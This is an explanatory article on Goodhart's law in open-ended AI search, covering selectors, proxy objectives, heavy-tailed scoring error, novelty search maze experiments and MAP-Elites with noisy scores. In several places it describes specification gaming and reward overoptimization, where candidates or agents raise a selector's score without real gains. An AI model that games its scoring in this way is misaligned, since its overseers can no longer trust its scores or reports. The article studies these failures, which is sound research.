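# Goodhart's law and the selectors of open-ended AI systems

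## What a selector is and why optimizing against it can fail

Open-ended search is a family of methods in artificial intelligence (AI) and in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers. These systems keep producing new and worthwhile things, such as robot behaviours, pictures, stories, computer programs or scientific papers, without a fixed end goal. The usual inspiration is biological evolution, which over billions of years produced an enormous variety of organisms, including humans, without anyone specifying them beforehand. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) gives Tierra (1991) as an early example. Tierra started with one hand-written program that copied itself inside a shared memory. That program's descendants came to include parasites, and then parasites of those parasites. In many recent systems, a large language model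 writes the candidates.

Most of these systems run a loop with four steps. The system generates a batch of candidates, each candidate gets a score, and only those with good scores stay. The system then makes altered copies of those that stayed, and the copies become the next batch. The candidates together form a *population*. Many systems also store past outputs in an *archive* to compare new outputs with old ones.

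The *selector* is whatever scores candidates and determines which are kept. It may be a formula, a test suite, a person clicking on the pictures they like, or a language model prompted to give marks out of ten. It may also be a property of the environment. In Tierra, for example, no one specified desirable features, and the programs that copied themselves most successfully left the most copies.

The people who run a search can rarely write down what they want from it, their *ideal objective*, as a formula. The selector therefore uses a *proxy*, a measurable score that stands in for that objective. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people make it a target. This danger is familiar in ordinary machine learning, where a program maximizes one score. It is less clear what happens in a varied population. Spreading innovation over many candidates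 may remove the danger of a badly specified goal, or it may only move it into the selector.

### Three levels of incentive

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman wrote from inside artificial life, and their paper separates three things that the word "goal" tends to run together.

The *ideal objective* is what the experimenter has in mind, including requirements too obvious to mention, such as that nobody gets hurt. The *explicit incentives* are what the experimenter builds into the algorithm, and they drive the search. The *agent incentives* are whatever the products of the search pursue, if those products can learn and pursue goals.

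In ordinary directed search, the explicit incentive is close to what the researcher wants. Someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the link is less certain. A researcher who hopes to get intelligence by imitating evolution rewards survival and reproduction, and trusts that intelligence will be among the results. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this researcher to an economic regulator or a research funder, who sets conditions for other people's inventions but doesn't directly control what they invent. They think this indirectness makes safety harder than it is in directed search.

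Their main case study is evolution, which they examine as if its ideal objective had been beneficial general intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which doesn't include intelligence, but intelligence evolved anyway. Humans' agent incentives then diverged from the explicit one. People feel hunger and sexual desire, which helped their ancestors reproduce, but they also overeat and use birth control.

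Ecoffet and colleagues see much of this divergence as good. Most of what people value on reflection, such as justice and creativity, would disappear from a society that optimized ruthlessly for offspring. A designer might therefore *want* the agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them, which is hard to reconcile with the usual aim of AI safety, to tie a system closely to a well-chosen objective. Ecoffet and colleagues leave this tension unresolved and say that they have few confident recommendations. Their examples of steering include both success and failure. Breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations, but the people who released cane toads in Australia to control a pest severely damaged ecosystems and failed to control the pest.

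The third level, agent incentives, is absent from many of the populations that now matter, because pictures, sorting programs and drafts of papers have no desires. The explicit incentives still work without it. After a thousand rounds, the population consists of what the selector let through, plus variations on it. Similarly, people bred docile dogs from wolves that had no wish to become docile. An inspector could examine every member of such a population and find none pursuing a bad goal, even though the population had drifted far from what its makers wanted. In this sense, aligning a population is a matter of aligning its selector.

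### The hope of doing without an objective

Many people in the field would instead emphasize a standard worry in AI safety, which Ecoffet and colleagues also discuss. The worry is that a powerful optimizer will pursue one trivial objective, such as making as many paperclips as possible. A search that never commits to an objective seems to be the opposite of that. The purest case is novelty search, which rewards only difference from past behaviour and so, on this argument, has no objective to game.

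The most careful definition of open-endedness leaves out objectives. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines a system as open-ended for a given observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable. The observer uses a statistical model of the system to predict its later outputs. A loss function ℓ(t, T) measures how bad the prediction for time T is when the observer has seen the outputs up to an earlier time t. The system is novel if, for an observer who stops learning at t, there is always some output further on with a higher expected loss. It is learnable if seeing more of the history always lowers the expected loss.

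A television showing random static fails the first condition, because an observer who has learned the distribution of the static has nothing more to learn. A television that someone keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second condition.

This definition doesn't specify what the system should make, but it does leave room for preferences. Hughes and colleagues state that what counts as interesting depends on the observer's choice of loss function. This is fairly harmless when the observer is a person. But no person can watch every output of a fast system, so Hughes and colleagues suggest a "proxy observer" inside the system, which steers it towards what the real observer would find novel and learnable. They expect foundation models (large models trained on broad data, such as language models) to fill this role, since these models have absorbed a good deal of human taste. The same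 models can also produce the variations. A proxy observer is a selector, and its taste is a proxy for the real observer's taste.

Hughes and colleagues list specification gaming, which means exploiting a badly stated goal, among the risks. They add that open-ended systems often lack a well-defined objective, so the people in charge have nothing obvious to modify when they want a different result, which counts against the original hope.

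Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that without a fixed reward function, we can no longer predict that high-reward behaviour is more likely than low-reward behaviour. They also warn that designers may encode their values wrongly in the process itself, so that the system systematically favours results nobody wanted. They regard automated judges of what is worth pursuing, which they call models of interestingness, as proxies that may not match human values. They caution that even if populations of agents settle into cooperation by themselves in a controlled setting, that cooperation may not survive a long and weakly constrained run.

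Sheth and colleagues conclude that alignment is a distinct problem for open-ended AI because there is no predefined reward to match. This seems too strong for the systems built so far. Some component still scores each candidate or picks one over another, which is all Goodhart's law requires. Open-endedness changes where a designer should look for the mistake. These position papers also argue from definitions, analogies and a few reported incidents, and do not measure how far any selector's score diverged from what its designers wanted.

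### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

In a 1975 work on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the remark its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Several different things can go wrong under that heading. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe a regulator who cares about a goal G but cannot observe it, and who therefore acts on a metric M. In their basic case the regulator sets a threshold and permits only the states of the world in which M exceeds it. That is also a fair description of a selector with a pass mark. They distinguish four mechanisms by which the link between M and G can fail:

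- *Regressional*: the metric is imperfect, so selecting for it also selects for its errors. A thousand simulated robots get one noisy trial each, and the top scorer owes its place partly to skill and partly to luck.
- *Extremal*: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A physics simulator is accurate at walking pace, and the fastest robots in the population are those whose movements break its equations.
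- *Causal*: someone acts on the metric, or on something connected with it, in a way that leaves the goal behind. The good stories in a population happen to be long, so the system pads the next batch and the scores rise.
- *Adversarial*: an agent with other goals knows the metric and works to satisfy it. An author who wants a publication writes for the automated reviewer and forgets the readers.

The boundaries between the kinds of Goodhart's law are loose. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models tuned against a learned score, uses answer length as its example of the causal kind. Long answers and good answers may share a cause, such as having a lot to say. The learned score may then increase with length, so that selecting for a high score yields longer answers of no better quality. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's stricter account, selection alone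 can produce only the regressional and extremal kinds, and the causal kind requires an intervention, in this case someone lengthening the answers.

The four-step loop can involve both selection and intervention. Keeping the best candidates is selection. Making altered copies can be close to blind, as with random mutation, but it is an intervention on the metric when a language model rewrites the candidates and its prompt includes the scoring rule.

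Of the four kinds of failure, only the adversarial kind requires an agent, which may be a human. According to the 2022 study, adversarial failures were not expected in its experiments because the models of that time were too weak for adversarial strategies, and its results might not hold once models improved. Here, *gaming* a selector means raising its score without a matching gain in the ideal objective, so even a population of pictures, which has no intentions, can game a selector.

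### How much of a winning score is error

The regressional kind is the mildest of the four and the easiest to calculate. Suppose that each candidate has a true value G and that the selector's score is

M = G + error.

Suppose G and the error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The selector scores 1,000 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. How good is that candidate?

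Variances of independent quantities add, so M, the sum of G and the error, has variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.58. Since G and the error have the same distribution, each accounts for half of that score on average, and the winner's expected true value is about 2.29. The winner is also usually not the candidate with the highest true value. The highest true value among the 1,000 averages 3.24, nearly one standard deviation of G above the winner's expected true value.

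| Candidates scored | Winner's expected score M | Winner's expected true value G | Expected best true value in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The noisier the selector, the larger the share of the winner's score that is error. If the error's standard deviation is ε times that of the goal, a candidate with score M has an expected true value of M / (1 + ε²). This is four-fifths of the score when ε is one half, and one-fifth when ε is 2.

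Manheim and Garrabrant write that this effect cannot be avoided, since any inexact metric diverges from the goal in the tail, but it can be corrected for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional kind the easiest form to beat and recommends Bayesian reasoning, which in the example above means cutting every score in half. The winner's estimated value is then no longer inflated, but the selector still keeps the same candidate unless some scores are noisier than others. Noisier scores shrink more, which can change the ranking. The correction also requires knowing how large the errors are.

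In this simple model, more selection never hurts. Going from 1,000 candidates to a million raises both the winner's true value and the error in its score by 1.15, so anyone who measures progress by the selector's scores will overestimate it by a factor of two.

### When the error has a heavier tail than the goal

That reassuring result depends on how the error is distributed. Normal distributions have thin tails, so an error of five standard deviations almost never happens. Many quantities instead have heavy tails, and their rare values can be enormous. The standard example is a *power law*.

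In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) keep the equation M = G + error and study the correlation between M and G among the top scorers only. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when further selection on M no longer helps the goal, and *strong* when it does harm. With normal errors, the correlation among the top scorers fades, but extremely slowly. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error has an exponential tail, which is somewhat heavier than a normal one, the correlation is exactly zero beyond a certain cutoff and the true value stops improving. With power-law errors, the correlation becomes negative.

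The last result may look odd, since the error is independent of the goal. Their explanation is that under a power law, the larger the value an error is known to exceed, the further above that value it is expected to be. For example, if errors above any large number x average 1.5x and the cut-off score is 3, a worthless candidate (G = 0) needs an error of at least 3 to pass. The worthless candidates that pass have an average error of 4.5, and so an average score of 4.5. A perfect candidate (G = 1) needs an error of at least 2. The perfect candidates that pass have an average error of 3 and an average score of 4, which is lower than the average for the worthless candidates that pass.

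Perfect candidates pass the cut-off more often, about 3.4 times as often in this example, so a moderate cut-off still helps somewhat. At a cut-off of 30, the advantage shrinks to about 11 per cent. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations for this kind of error, the average true value of the selected group rises at first as selection tightens, then falls sharply to the average expected from a random draw.

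They turn this into a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors: selecting a smaller fraction than about ε can be counterproductive. If the proxy correlates with the goal at 0.9 over the whole population, the rule is to keep at least the top 49 per cent. At 0.99 the limit is 14 per cent. Keeping the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995, and by the same formula keeping the best one in 1,000 requires about 0.9999995. With normal errors, a correlation of 0.995 would permit selection down to less than one in a billion billion, whereas the heavy-tailed rule stops at one in ten.

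Whether M remains a good guide at the highest scores depends on whether the goal or the selector's error has the heavier tail. If the goal does, M becomes an excellent guide there, because extreme scores then come mostly from extreme merit. This favours open-ended search in fields where a rare discovery is worth vastly more than a typical one, provided that the selector's worst mistakes stay modest. Few selectors come with any evidence about their worst mistakes, and a correlation measured on ordinary outputs provides almost none.

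All of this assumes that the error is independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that without independence, hard selection on M can drive G towards minus infinity if the worst candidates have the heaviest errors. They also simulate a milder case, in which a recommendation algorithm's user gradually comes to like whatever the algorithm has been showing, and the proxy underestimates this drift in taste. Across 100,000 randomly drawn algorithms, the correlation between proxy and goal was 0.8. The highest score on the true goal was 56,539, but the algorithm that scored highest on the proxy scored only 986 on the true goal. They call the simulation only suggestive. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal treatment without assuming independence.

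### Rising, then falling

The same rise and fall appears even when no one adds random error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial which actions earn reward. The researchers generated small artificial worlds (grids, trees, random networks of states) and gave each a true reward and a series of proxies at increasing distances from it. They then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure and recorded the true reward.

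The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, so Goodhart's law describes a common danger with many exceptions. Proxies closer to the true reward produced fewer drops.

The paper's explanation is geometric. Each policy, or way of behaving, can be described by how often it takes each action in each state. Described this way, all the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in the same space. Optimization starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. As long as the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, this first stretch improves both. When the path hits a face, it turns and follows the face in a direction that still increases the proxy reward but may reduce the true reward. Each further face forces another turn that may do the same, so stronger optimization makes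 a fall in the true reward more likely.

These were single learners in toy worlds of at most a few hundred states, so the result applies to populations of stories or programs only by analogy. The analogy seems good because, early in a search, there are many ways to improve a bad candidate, and nearly all of them both raise its score and make it better in its makers' view. As those run out, the remaining ways to raise the score are increasingly ones that the selector's makers would not consider improvements.

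Karwowski and colleagues also derived a stopping rule. Given an upper bound on the angle between proxy and true reward, it halts optimization before any true reward compatible with that bound could start to fall. In their tests, the rule prevented every drop but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. It is also awkward for an open-ended search, which is supposed to continue.

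### Why long runs with an archive raise the pressure

*Optimization pressure* is how strongly a search selects on the proxy. Its simplest measure is the number of candidates tried for each one kept. Each iteration of the loop is another draw. In a discussion of wasted computing power, Sheth and colleagues mention that FunSearch, a system that evolves programs, needed roughly a million iterations to find a useful new method for packing items into bins. A million draws corresponds to the bottom row of the table above. Unless the selector is nearly perfect, a heavy-tailed error would dominate selection long before that point.

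An archive adds to this because winners stay. If a newcomer can enter only by beating the stored score, that score is the maximum over everything the search has tried, and lucky errors accumulate in it. Suppose the archive holds the winner from the worked example, with a score of 4.58 and a true value of 2.29. A candidate with a true value of 3 and average luck scores 3, so the system discards it. Whenever scores are noisy, the same thing happens in each compartment of a MAP-Elites archive, which stores the best output found so far for each type.

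Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolutionary selection as an important special case, because each generation is produced from states selected in an earlier round. The worked example assumed that every draw came from the original population. A search that builds on earlier selections can reach scores that no number of independent draws from that population would plausibly produce.

How much harm this does depends on whether the error passes from parent to child. If the error was luck in a single trial, a close copy of the winner gets a fresh trial and can expect a score of about 2.29. The search loses time, but later rounds don't add to the error. If the error comes from a fixed blind spot in the selector, such as overrating confident prose, the copy keeps the full score of 4.58. Some of its variants will be even more confident, and the selector will keep those in the next round.

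Scoring the winners again removes the first kind of error but not the second, because the same selector will repeat the same mistake every time. Finding the second kind requires an *independent check*, a measure of the ideal objective that the search had no chance to optimize. Examples include ratings by people who do not know where an output came from, or exact verification where the subject allows it.

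## Novelty search: rewarding distance from past behaviour

Novelty search is an evolutionary algorithm that scores each candidate by how much its behaviour differs from behaviour the search has already produced. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced it in 2008, and their *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) is the standard account. They wanted a way around *deception*, their word for an objective that points a search in the wrong direction. One of their examples is a finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when someone pulls their fingers apart. Pulling looks like progress, but the way out is to push the fingers together. A search that rewards only visible progress would discard every candidate that pushed, because pushing looks like a step back.

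Lehman and Stanley argue in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that the more ambitious a goal is, the less a measure of closeness to it helps a search find the intermediate steps. They therefore removed the goal from the selector.

### How the algorithm scores a candidate

The algorithm runs the loop from the previous section with an unusual score:

1. The experimenter chooses a *behaviour descriptor*, the few numbers that stand for what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, these can be the coordinates of the point where it stops.
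2. The program tries out each candidate and records its descriptor.
3. It finds the k nearest descriptors in the current population and the archive, and averages their distances from the new one.
4. If this average exceeds a threshold, the candidate enters the archive.
5. The highest-scoring candidates reproduce with mutations, and their offspring go through the same steps.

Written as a formula, the novelty of a candidate x is

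ρ(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k,

where d₁ to dₖ are the distances to its k nearest neighbours. In their maze experiments, Lehman and Stanley set k to 15, used the squared straight-line distance and started with an archive threshold of 6.

For example, let k = 3 and suppose that earlier robots stopped at (10, 10), (11, 10), (10, 12), (20, 10) and (20, 20). If the next robot stops at (11, 11), the squared distances to its three nearest neighbours are 1, 2 and 2. Its novelty is their mean, 1.67, which is too low for the archive. If it stops at (14, 13) instead, the squared distances are 17, 18 and 25, so its novelty is 20 and it enters the archive.

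The second score falls as more robots stop at the same point. Another robot that stops at (14, 13) has squared distances of 0, 17 and 18 and scores 11.67. A third robot there scores 5.67, which is below the threshold. The selector therefore keeps pushing the population towards places where few robots have stopped, and the experimenter never has to specify where the goal is.

### The deceptive maze

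Lehman and Stanley tested the idea with simulated robots in mazes. Each robot had six sensors for the distance to obstacles and four for the rough direction of the goal, and a small neural network turned these readings into movement. An algorithm called NEAT evolved the networks, starting with simple ones and gradually adding nodes and connections. The mazes contained dead ends that brought a robot close to the goal but didn't lead to it.

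The experiment compared three selectors and kept the rest of the algorithm the same. The fitness-based selector rewarded robots for stopping close to the goal, novelty search used each robot's stopping point as its descriptor, and a control assigned random scores. A run counted as solved when a robot finished within five units of the goal.

| Maze | Novelty search | Fitness-based search | Random scores |
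|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 runs | 21 of 40 runs |
| Hard | 39 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 runs | 2 of 100 runs | not reported |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average and fitness-based search 56,334. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than random scores. (A later passage of the paper gives fitness-based search four successes instead of three, which changes nothing.)

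Novelty search also did better on a harder task, though by a smaller margin. Over 50 runs with a simulated two-legged robot, it produced walkers that covered 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, against 2.88 metres for walkers selected for distance. Early in such a search, nearly every robot falls over. Selecting for distance favours the robot that falls furthest, whereas novelty search soon stops rewarding falls because they are no longer new.

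*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013) recounts an earlier experiment that also provides evidence that objectives can mislead. Users of Picbreeder, a website where people evolve images by choosing the ones they like, had reached a picture of a skull in 74 generations. When researchers made that skull the target of the same evolutionary algorithm, 20 attempts of 30,000 generations each failed to reproduce it. This supports the criticism of objectives more than it supports the novelty formula, because Picbreeder's users selected images according to their own taste.

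The maze results also depended on an exact check, separate from the novelty score, of whether the robot had reached the goal after each trial. Novelty search supplied the candidates, and the check identified the one that people wanted. An open-ended search has no final goal to check for, so it keeps whatever the formula scores highly, and its makers have to hope that the result is worth having.

### The same maze without its walls

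Inside an enclosed maze, a robot can hardly reach a new place without learning to steer around walls. Lehman and Stanley suspected that this was why rewarding novelty had worked so well, so they removed two walls from the hard maze, which let robots drive out into unlimited empty space. Novelty search solved this maze in 5 of 100 runs, not significantly better than the 2 of 100 for fitness-based search.

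Under the scoring formula, the empty ground could attract the search. A robot that stops at least 30 units from every earlier stopping point has a novelty of at least 30², or 900, while the robot that found a new spot in the worked example scored 20. Driving off in a slightly different direction takes no navigational skill, and there is always more ground to cover. This is an extremal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, because new stopping points indicated navigational skill only inside the walls.

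This explanation remains an inference, because the published result is only a count of solved runs. The open maze may have been harder for any selector, since fitness-based search also solved a smaller share of runs than before. Still, Lehman and Stanley had predicted this failure, and novelty search's success rate fell sharply, from 39 in 40 to 1 in 20, when only two walls were removed.

Their response was *minimal criteria novelty search* (2010). The experimenter sets a condition, and any candidate that fails it gets a novelty score of zero. Otherwise, the candidate keeps its ordinary score. The method is modelled on natural evolution, in which organisms live in many different ways but must all reproduce to continue their line. In the open maze, for example, the condition could be that a robot must stop within the original boundary. The robot with a score of 900 would then get zero.

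This repair has drawbacks. Until some candidate meets the condition, every score is zero and selection is random, so a demanding condition may require the experimenter to supply a suitable starting candidate. The condition also removes stepping stones. If the only route to the goal led out of the maze and back in, the rule about the boundary would eliminate the robots that had learned the first half of the route. Most importantly, someone must choose the minimum. That choice puts part of the ideal objective back into the selector as a threshold, and a badly chosen threshold can mislead a search just as a badly chosen goal can.

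### What the disagreement is about

Lehman and Stanley claim that novelty search is immune to deception because it ignores the objective. Twelve years later, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) replied in *OMNI*, which describes a method that uses a language model to identify interesting tasks. They invoke Goodhart's law against all hand-written formulas for qualities such as novelty and diversity, arguing that an agent could satisfy a novelty measure by producing endless trivial solutions that differ only on the surface. The works they cite for this include Lehman and Stanley's paper on novelty search.

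Lehman and Stanley co-wrote *OMNI* with two others, so it partly revises their own view. The revision is only partial because they had already remarked in 2011 that a search could go on forever producing robots that stop at slightly different points in the maze, and that a human observer would find the results underwhelming.

The two claims also concern different questions. Lehman and Stanley tested whether a search can reach a known goal without being rewarded for approaching it. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a search with no known goal will keep producing things worth having. A selector can succeed at the first task and fail at the second. In the enclosed maze, trivial variations only used up computing time, since Lehman and Stanley needed just one robot to reach the goal.

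Neither side has tested the second question by comparing directly with novelty search. *OMNI* used uniform sampling of tasks and a measure of learning progress as its baselines, and its case against novelty formulas relies on argument and earlier work.

One of the 2011 experiments counts against a simple version of the objection. Lehman and Stanley lengthened the descriptor from a single stopping point to 200 positions along the robot's path, or 400 numbers. A vast number of meandering routes then counted as different, but the search still solved the hard maze consistently, with no significant loss of speed. They attribute this to NEAT, which tries simple networks first and so postpones the most chaotic behaviour.

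The walls probably helped too, since they confined all 200 of those positions. A large descriptor space seems less dangerous than one where candidates can easily keep moving in some direction, as in the maze with missing walls.

### Coverage, and what the descriptor leaves out

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) explain much of this pattern in *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective*. They argue that in the long run novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space, and they checked the consistency of their model on a classic novelty search experiment.

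Sampling behaviours uniformly is a worthwhile result because no one can do it directly. An experimenter can draw neural networks at random, but their behaviours will not be spread evenly, and many of them may end in the same few corners. Novelty search corrects for this by giving less reward to behaviours in crowded regions.

If the search ends up covering the descriptor space evenly, the share of useful outputs depends on how much of that space is useful. Suppose an enclosed maze measures 200 by 200 units and the target is a circle with a radius of 5 units. The target's area is about 78.5 square units, so roughly one sample in 509 would land in it. If robots could spread over an area of 2,000 by 2,000 units, with the same novelty formula and the same goal, only about one in 51,000 would.

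On this account, Lehman and Stanley are right about deception, because a search that covers the space evenly eventually reaches the goal, wherever the dead ends lie. Zhang and colleagues are also right, because evenly covering a space made up mostly of trivial differences yields mostly trivial outputs. However, the theory describes behaviour in the limit and is less informative about the early part of a search, when coverage is still patchy.

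The descriptor determines which of the two outcomes occurs, and choosing it requires knowledge of the goal. The stopping point worked well in the maze because the task was to stop in a particular place. If the descriptor had been average speed, a robot at the goal would have looked the same as any other robot that drove at that speed. For the walking robot, Lehman and Stanley recorded the body's position once a second, because rhythm is essential to walking. They advise experimenters to treat behaviours as the same when they differ only in ways unrelated to the objective. The ideal objective thus enters the selector through the choice of which differences count.

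In one test of a poor descriptor, they used the fitness score, which measured the robot's closeness to the goal. Robots equally far from the goal then counted as identical even if they were on opposite sides of it, and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

Crude descriptors did much better as long as they kept distant places apart, because losing precision did far less harm than confusing a dead end with a stepping stone. The researchers laid grids of 24 different sizes over the maze and treated all stopping points in the same square as one behaviour. Only 4 of 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 trials. Even the worst grid, with 16 squares, took only about three times as long as the exact coordinates.

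The archive may soften the effects of a bad descriptor. It is usually explained as a way to stop a search from returning to places it has already visited. Salehi et al. (2021) note that earlier versions of novelty search without an archive, which compared candidates only with the current population, seemed to explore less reliably, and they propose ways to measure this cycling. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, dispute the usual explanation, arguing that going back is often desirable and that the archive can make it possible. In their view, one of the archive's key effects is counterbalancing biases in exploration, including those caused by inadequate measures of behaviour. Their evidence consists of low-dimensional and analytical examples. An archive can only even out coverage of the space the descriptor defines, so it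 cannot register a difference that the descriptor omits.

Novelty search isn't entirely free of objectives either. In *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, Wiegand studied simplified versions of it and found that the score and the archive rule together create two clear aims, which are to spread out over the space and to stay efficiently packed while doing so. These versions converge on a net of points spaced so that no part of the space is far from one.

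In a bounded descriptor space, the archive eventually covers the whole space and nothing new qualifies for it. In an unbounded one, the search can continue forever, but it may drift into differences that don't matter, as it did in the open maze. To keep producing worthwhile things, open-ended search would need a descriptor space that never runs out and in which most differences matter, and nobody knows how to define one for stories or scientific ideas.

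The selector also shapes the candidates in a way that its formula does not specify. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) found in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* that the constantly changing score favours individuals that are very mobile in behaviour space. A family of robots that keeps stopping in the same place loses its novelty, while a family whose mutants land far away keeps scoring well. Over time, even in a bounded space, the population comes to consist of robots whose offspring readily behave differently. This side effect is welcome here because it makes further discoveries easier.

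A person can also supply the missing judgement. Woolley and Stanley let a user pick promising robots from a screen and then choose between an ordinary round of breeding, a short burst of novelty search and a round of fitness-based optimization. In the same deceptive mazes, this combination outperformed novelty search alone by a factor of three to four. It was also eight to ten times faster in real time, including the time the person took to choose. But people tire quickly, and a typical session of this kind of breeding lasts only 10 to 20 generations.

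Some later algorithms avoid hand-written descriptors by training an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. They use these numbers as the descriptor. This saves the designer work, but it doesn't ensure that the descriptor captures the differences that matter. Training a network to reconstruct camera images favours encoding whatever fills most of the picture, which may be the colour of the floor rather than the position of the robot.

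### Randomness always looks new

*Curiosity-driven* reinforcement learning has a related problem. It rewards a program for finding things it cannot yet predict, and the reward is usually the program's prediction error. When the program learns how a door works, the error shrinks and the program moves on. But if it finds a coin that lands on 0 or 1 with equal chance, the best prediction is always 0.5, so the squared error, and with it the reward, stays at 0.25 on every toss.

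Researchers call this the *noisy-television problem*, after a screen that keeps showing unpredictable images. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put such a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. With the television there, the agent learned to reach the goal far more slowly.

Measuring distance from an archive does not prevent novelty search from rewarding noise if the descriptor records that noise. Suppose the descriptor is the whole image on a screen of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white at random. Two such images differ in about 5,000 of their 10,000 pixels, with a standard deviation of 50. Even with a million images in the archive, the nearest one to a new image would differ from it in about 4,760 pixels. The novelty of static therefore falls by less than 5 per cent after a million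 examples, and each new image still scores as highly novel.

Other measures of what is worth exploring have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues describe training schemes that favour tasks with high *regret*, the gap between the best known result and the average one. A lottery that pays 1 on one attempt in ten and nothing otherwise has a regret of 0.9, and practice will never reduce it. Such schemes may therefore favour tasks decided by chance over tasks an agent could learn.

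The common remedy is to reward *learning progress*, meaning a change in how well the agent predicts or performs. Static then produces no reward, because the agent can't get better at predicting it. But the objection about trivial variation remains, because an agent can make real progress on an endless series of tasks that differ only slightly from ones it has already learned, and learning progress doesn't measure whether those tasks are worth learning.

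## MAP-Elites with noisy scores: archives filled by luck

Novelty search rewards a candidate for being different, however badly it performs. Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of outputs that differ from one another and are each good of their kind. Such a collection can serve as a reserve. For example, a legged robot with a thousand stored gaits can switch to one that spares a damaged leg. The most widely used quality-diversity algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015.

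### The algorithm and the QD-score

The experimenter chooses a behaviour descriptor, as in novelty search, and also a *fitness*, a score for how well a candidate performs. A grid then divides the possible descriptor values into cells. For a two-legged robot, the descriptor might be the share of time that each foot touches the ground. A grid of 32 by 32 then has 1,024 cells, each for a slightly different gait. The algorithm runs as follows:

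1. The program generates some random candidates, tries them out and puts them in the cells that match their descriptors.
2. It picks parents at random from the filled cells.
3. It makes altered copies of the parents.
4. It runs each copy once and records the copy's fitness and descriptor.
5. If the matching cell is empty, the copy moves in. If the cell is occupied, the program keeps whichever of the two has the higher recorded fitness.
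6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until the computing budget runs out.

The candidate that occupies a cell is its *elite*. The usual measure of success is the *QD-score*, the sum of the elites' fitness values. If three cells hold elites with fitness 5, 7 and 3, the QD-score is 15. A candidate with fitness 2 that lands in an empty cell raises it to 17, and one with fitness 6 that then replaces the 3 raises it to 20. Researchers usually shift or rescale negative fitness values first, because otherwise filling a cell could lower the total.

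The novelty formula can reward trivial variations indefinitely. The grid prevents this because a candidate that differs only slightly from the elite in its cell has to outperform it. But MAP-Elites relies on two measurements, fitness and descriptor, and either can be wrong.

### How luck gets into a cell

In many tasks, the same candidate gets a different result each time it is run. A simulated robot may start each trial in a slightly different posture, and a real one has imprecise sensors and motors. MAP-Elites nevertheless runs each candidate once and never tests an elite again.

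Luck in the fitness score can keep better controllers out of the archive. Suppose a controller scores 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the search produces 100 nearly identical copies of it that all land in the same cell. The best of the 100 trials will score about 125, and the archive keeps that score. The QD-score has risen by 25, although the robot walks no better. A better controller, with an average of 110, now needs a trial 1.5 standard deviations above its own average to get in. It will fail about 14 times out of 15, and when it succeeds, its recorded score will be inflated too. This is the regressional error of the M = G + error model, repeated in every cell.

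Noise in the descriptor makes the archive look more varied than it is. Each cell in the example grid covers about 3 percentage points of ground contact. If a controller keeps a robot's foot on the ground half the time on average, but single trials vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, copies of it will land in about a dozen cells along that dimension, and the archive will appear to contain a dozen gaits. Hard-to-reach cells are especially likely to hold misplaced controllers, because the first controller to land in an empty cell is kept whatever its score.

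*Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) cites earlier work which found that MAP-Elites favours candidates with very variable descriptors. An erratic controller gets entries in many cells, and each entry is another chance to survive and reproduce. A lucky trial can also record too high a score in a cell where the candidate doesn't belong.

### The recorded archive and the corrected one

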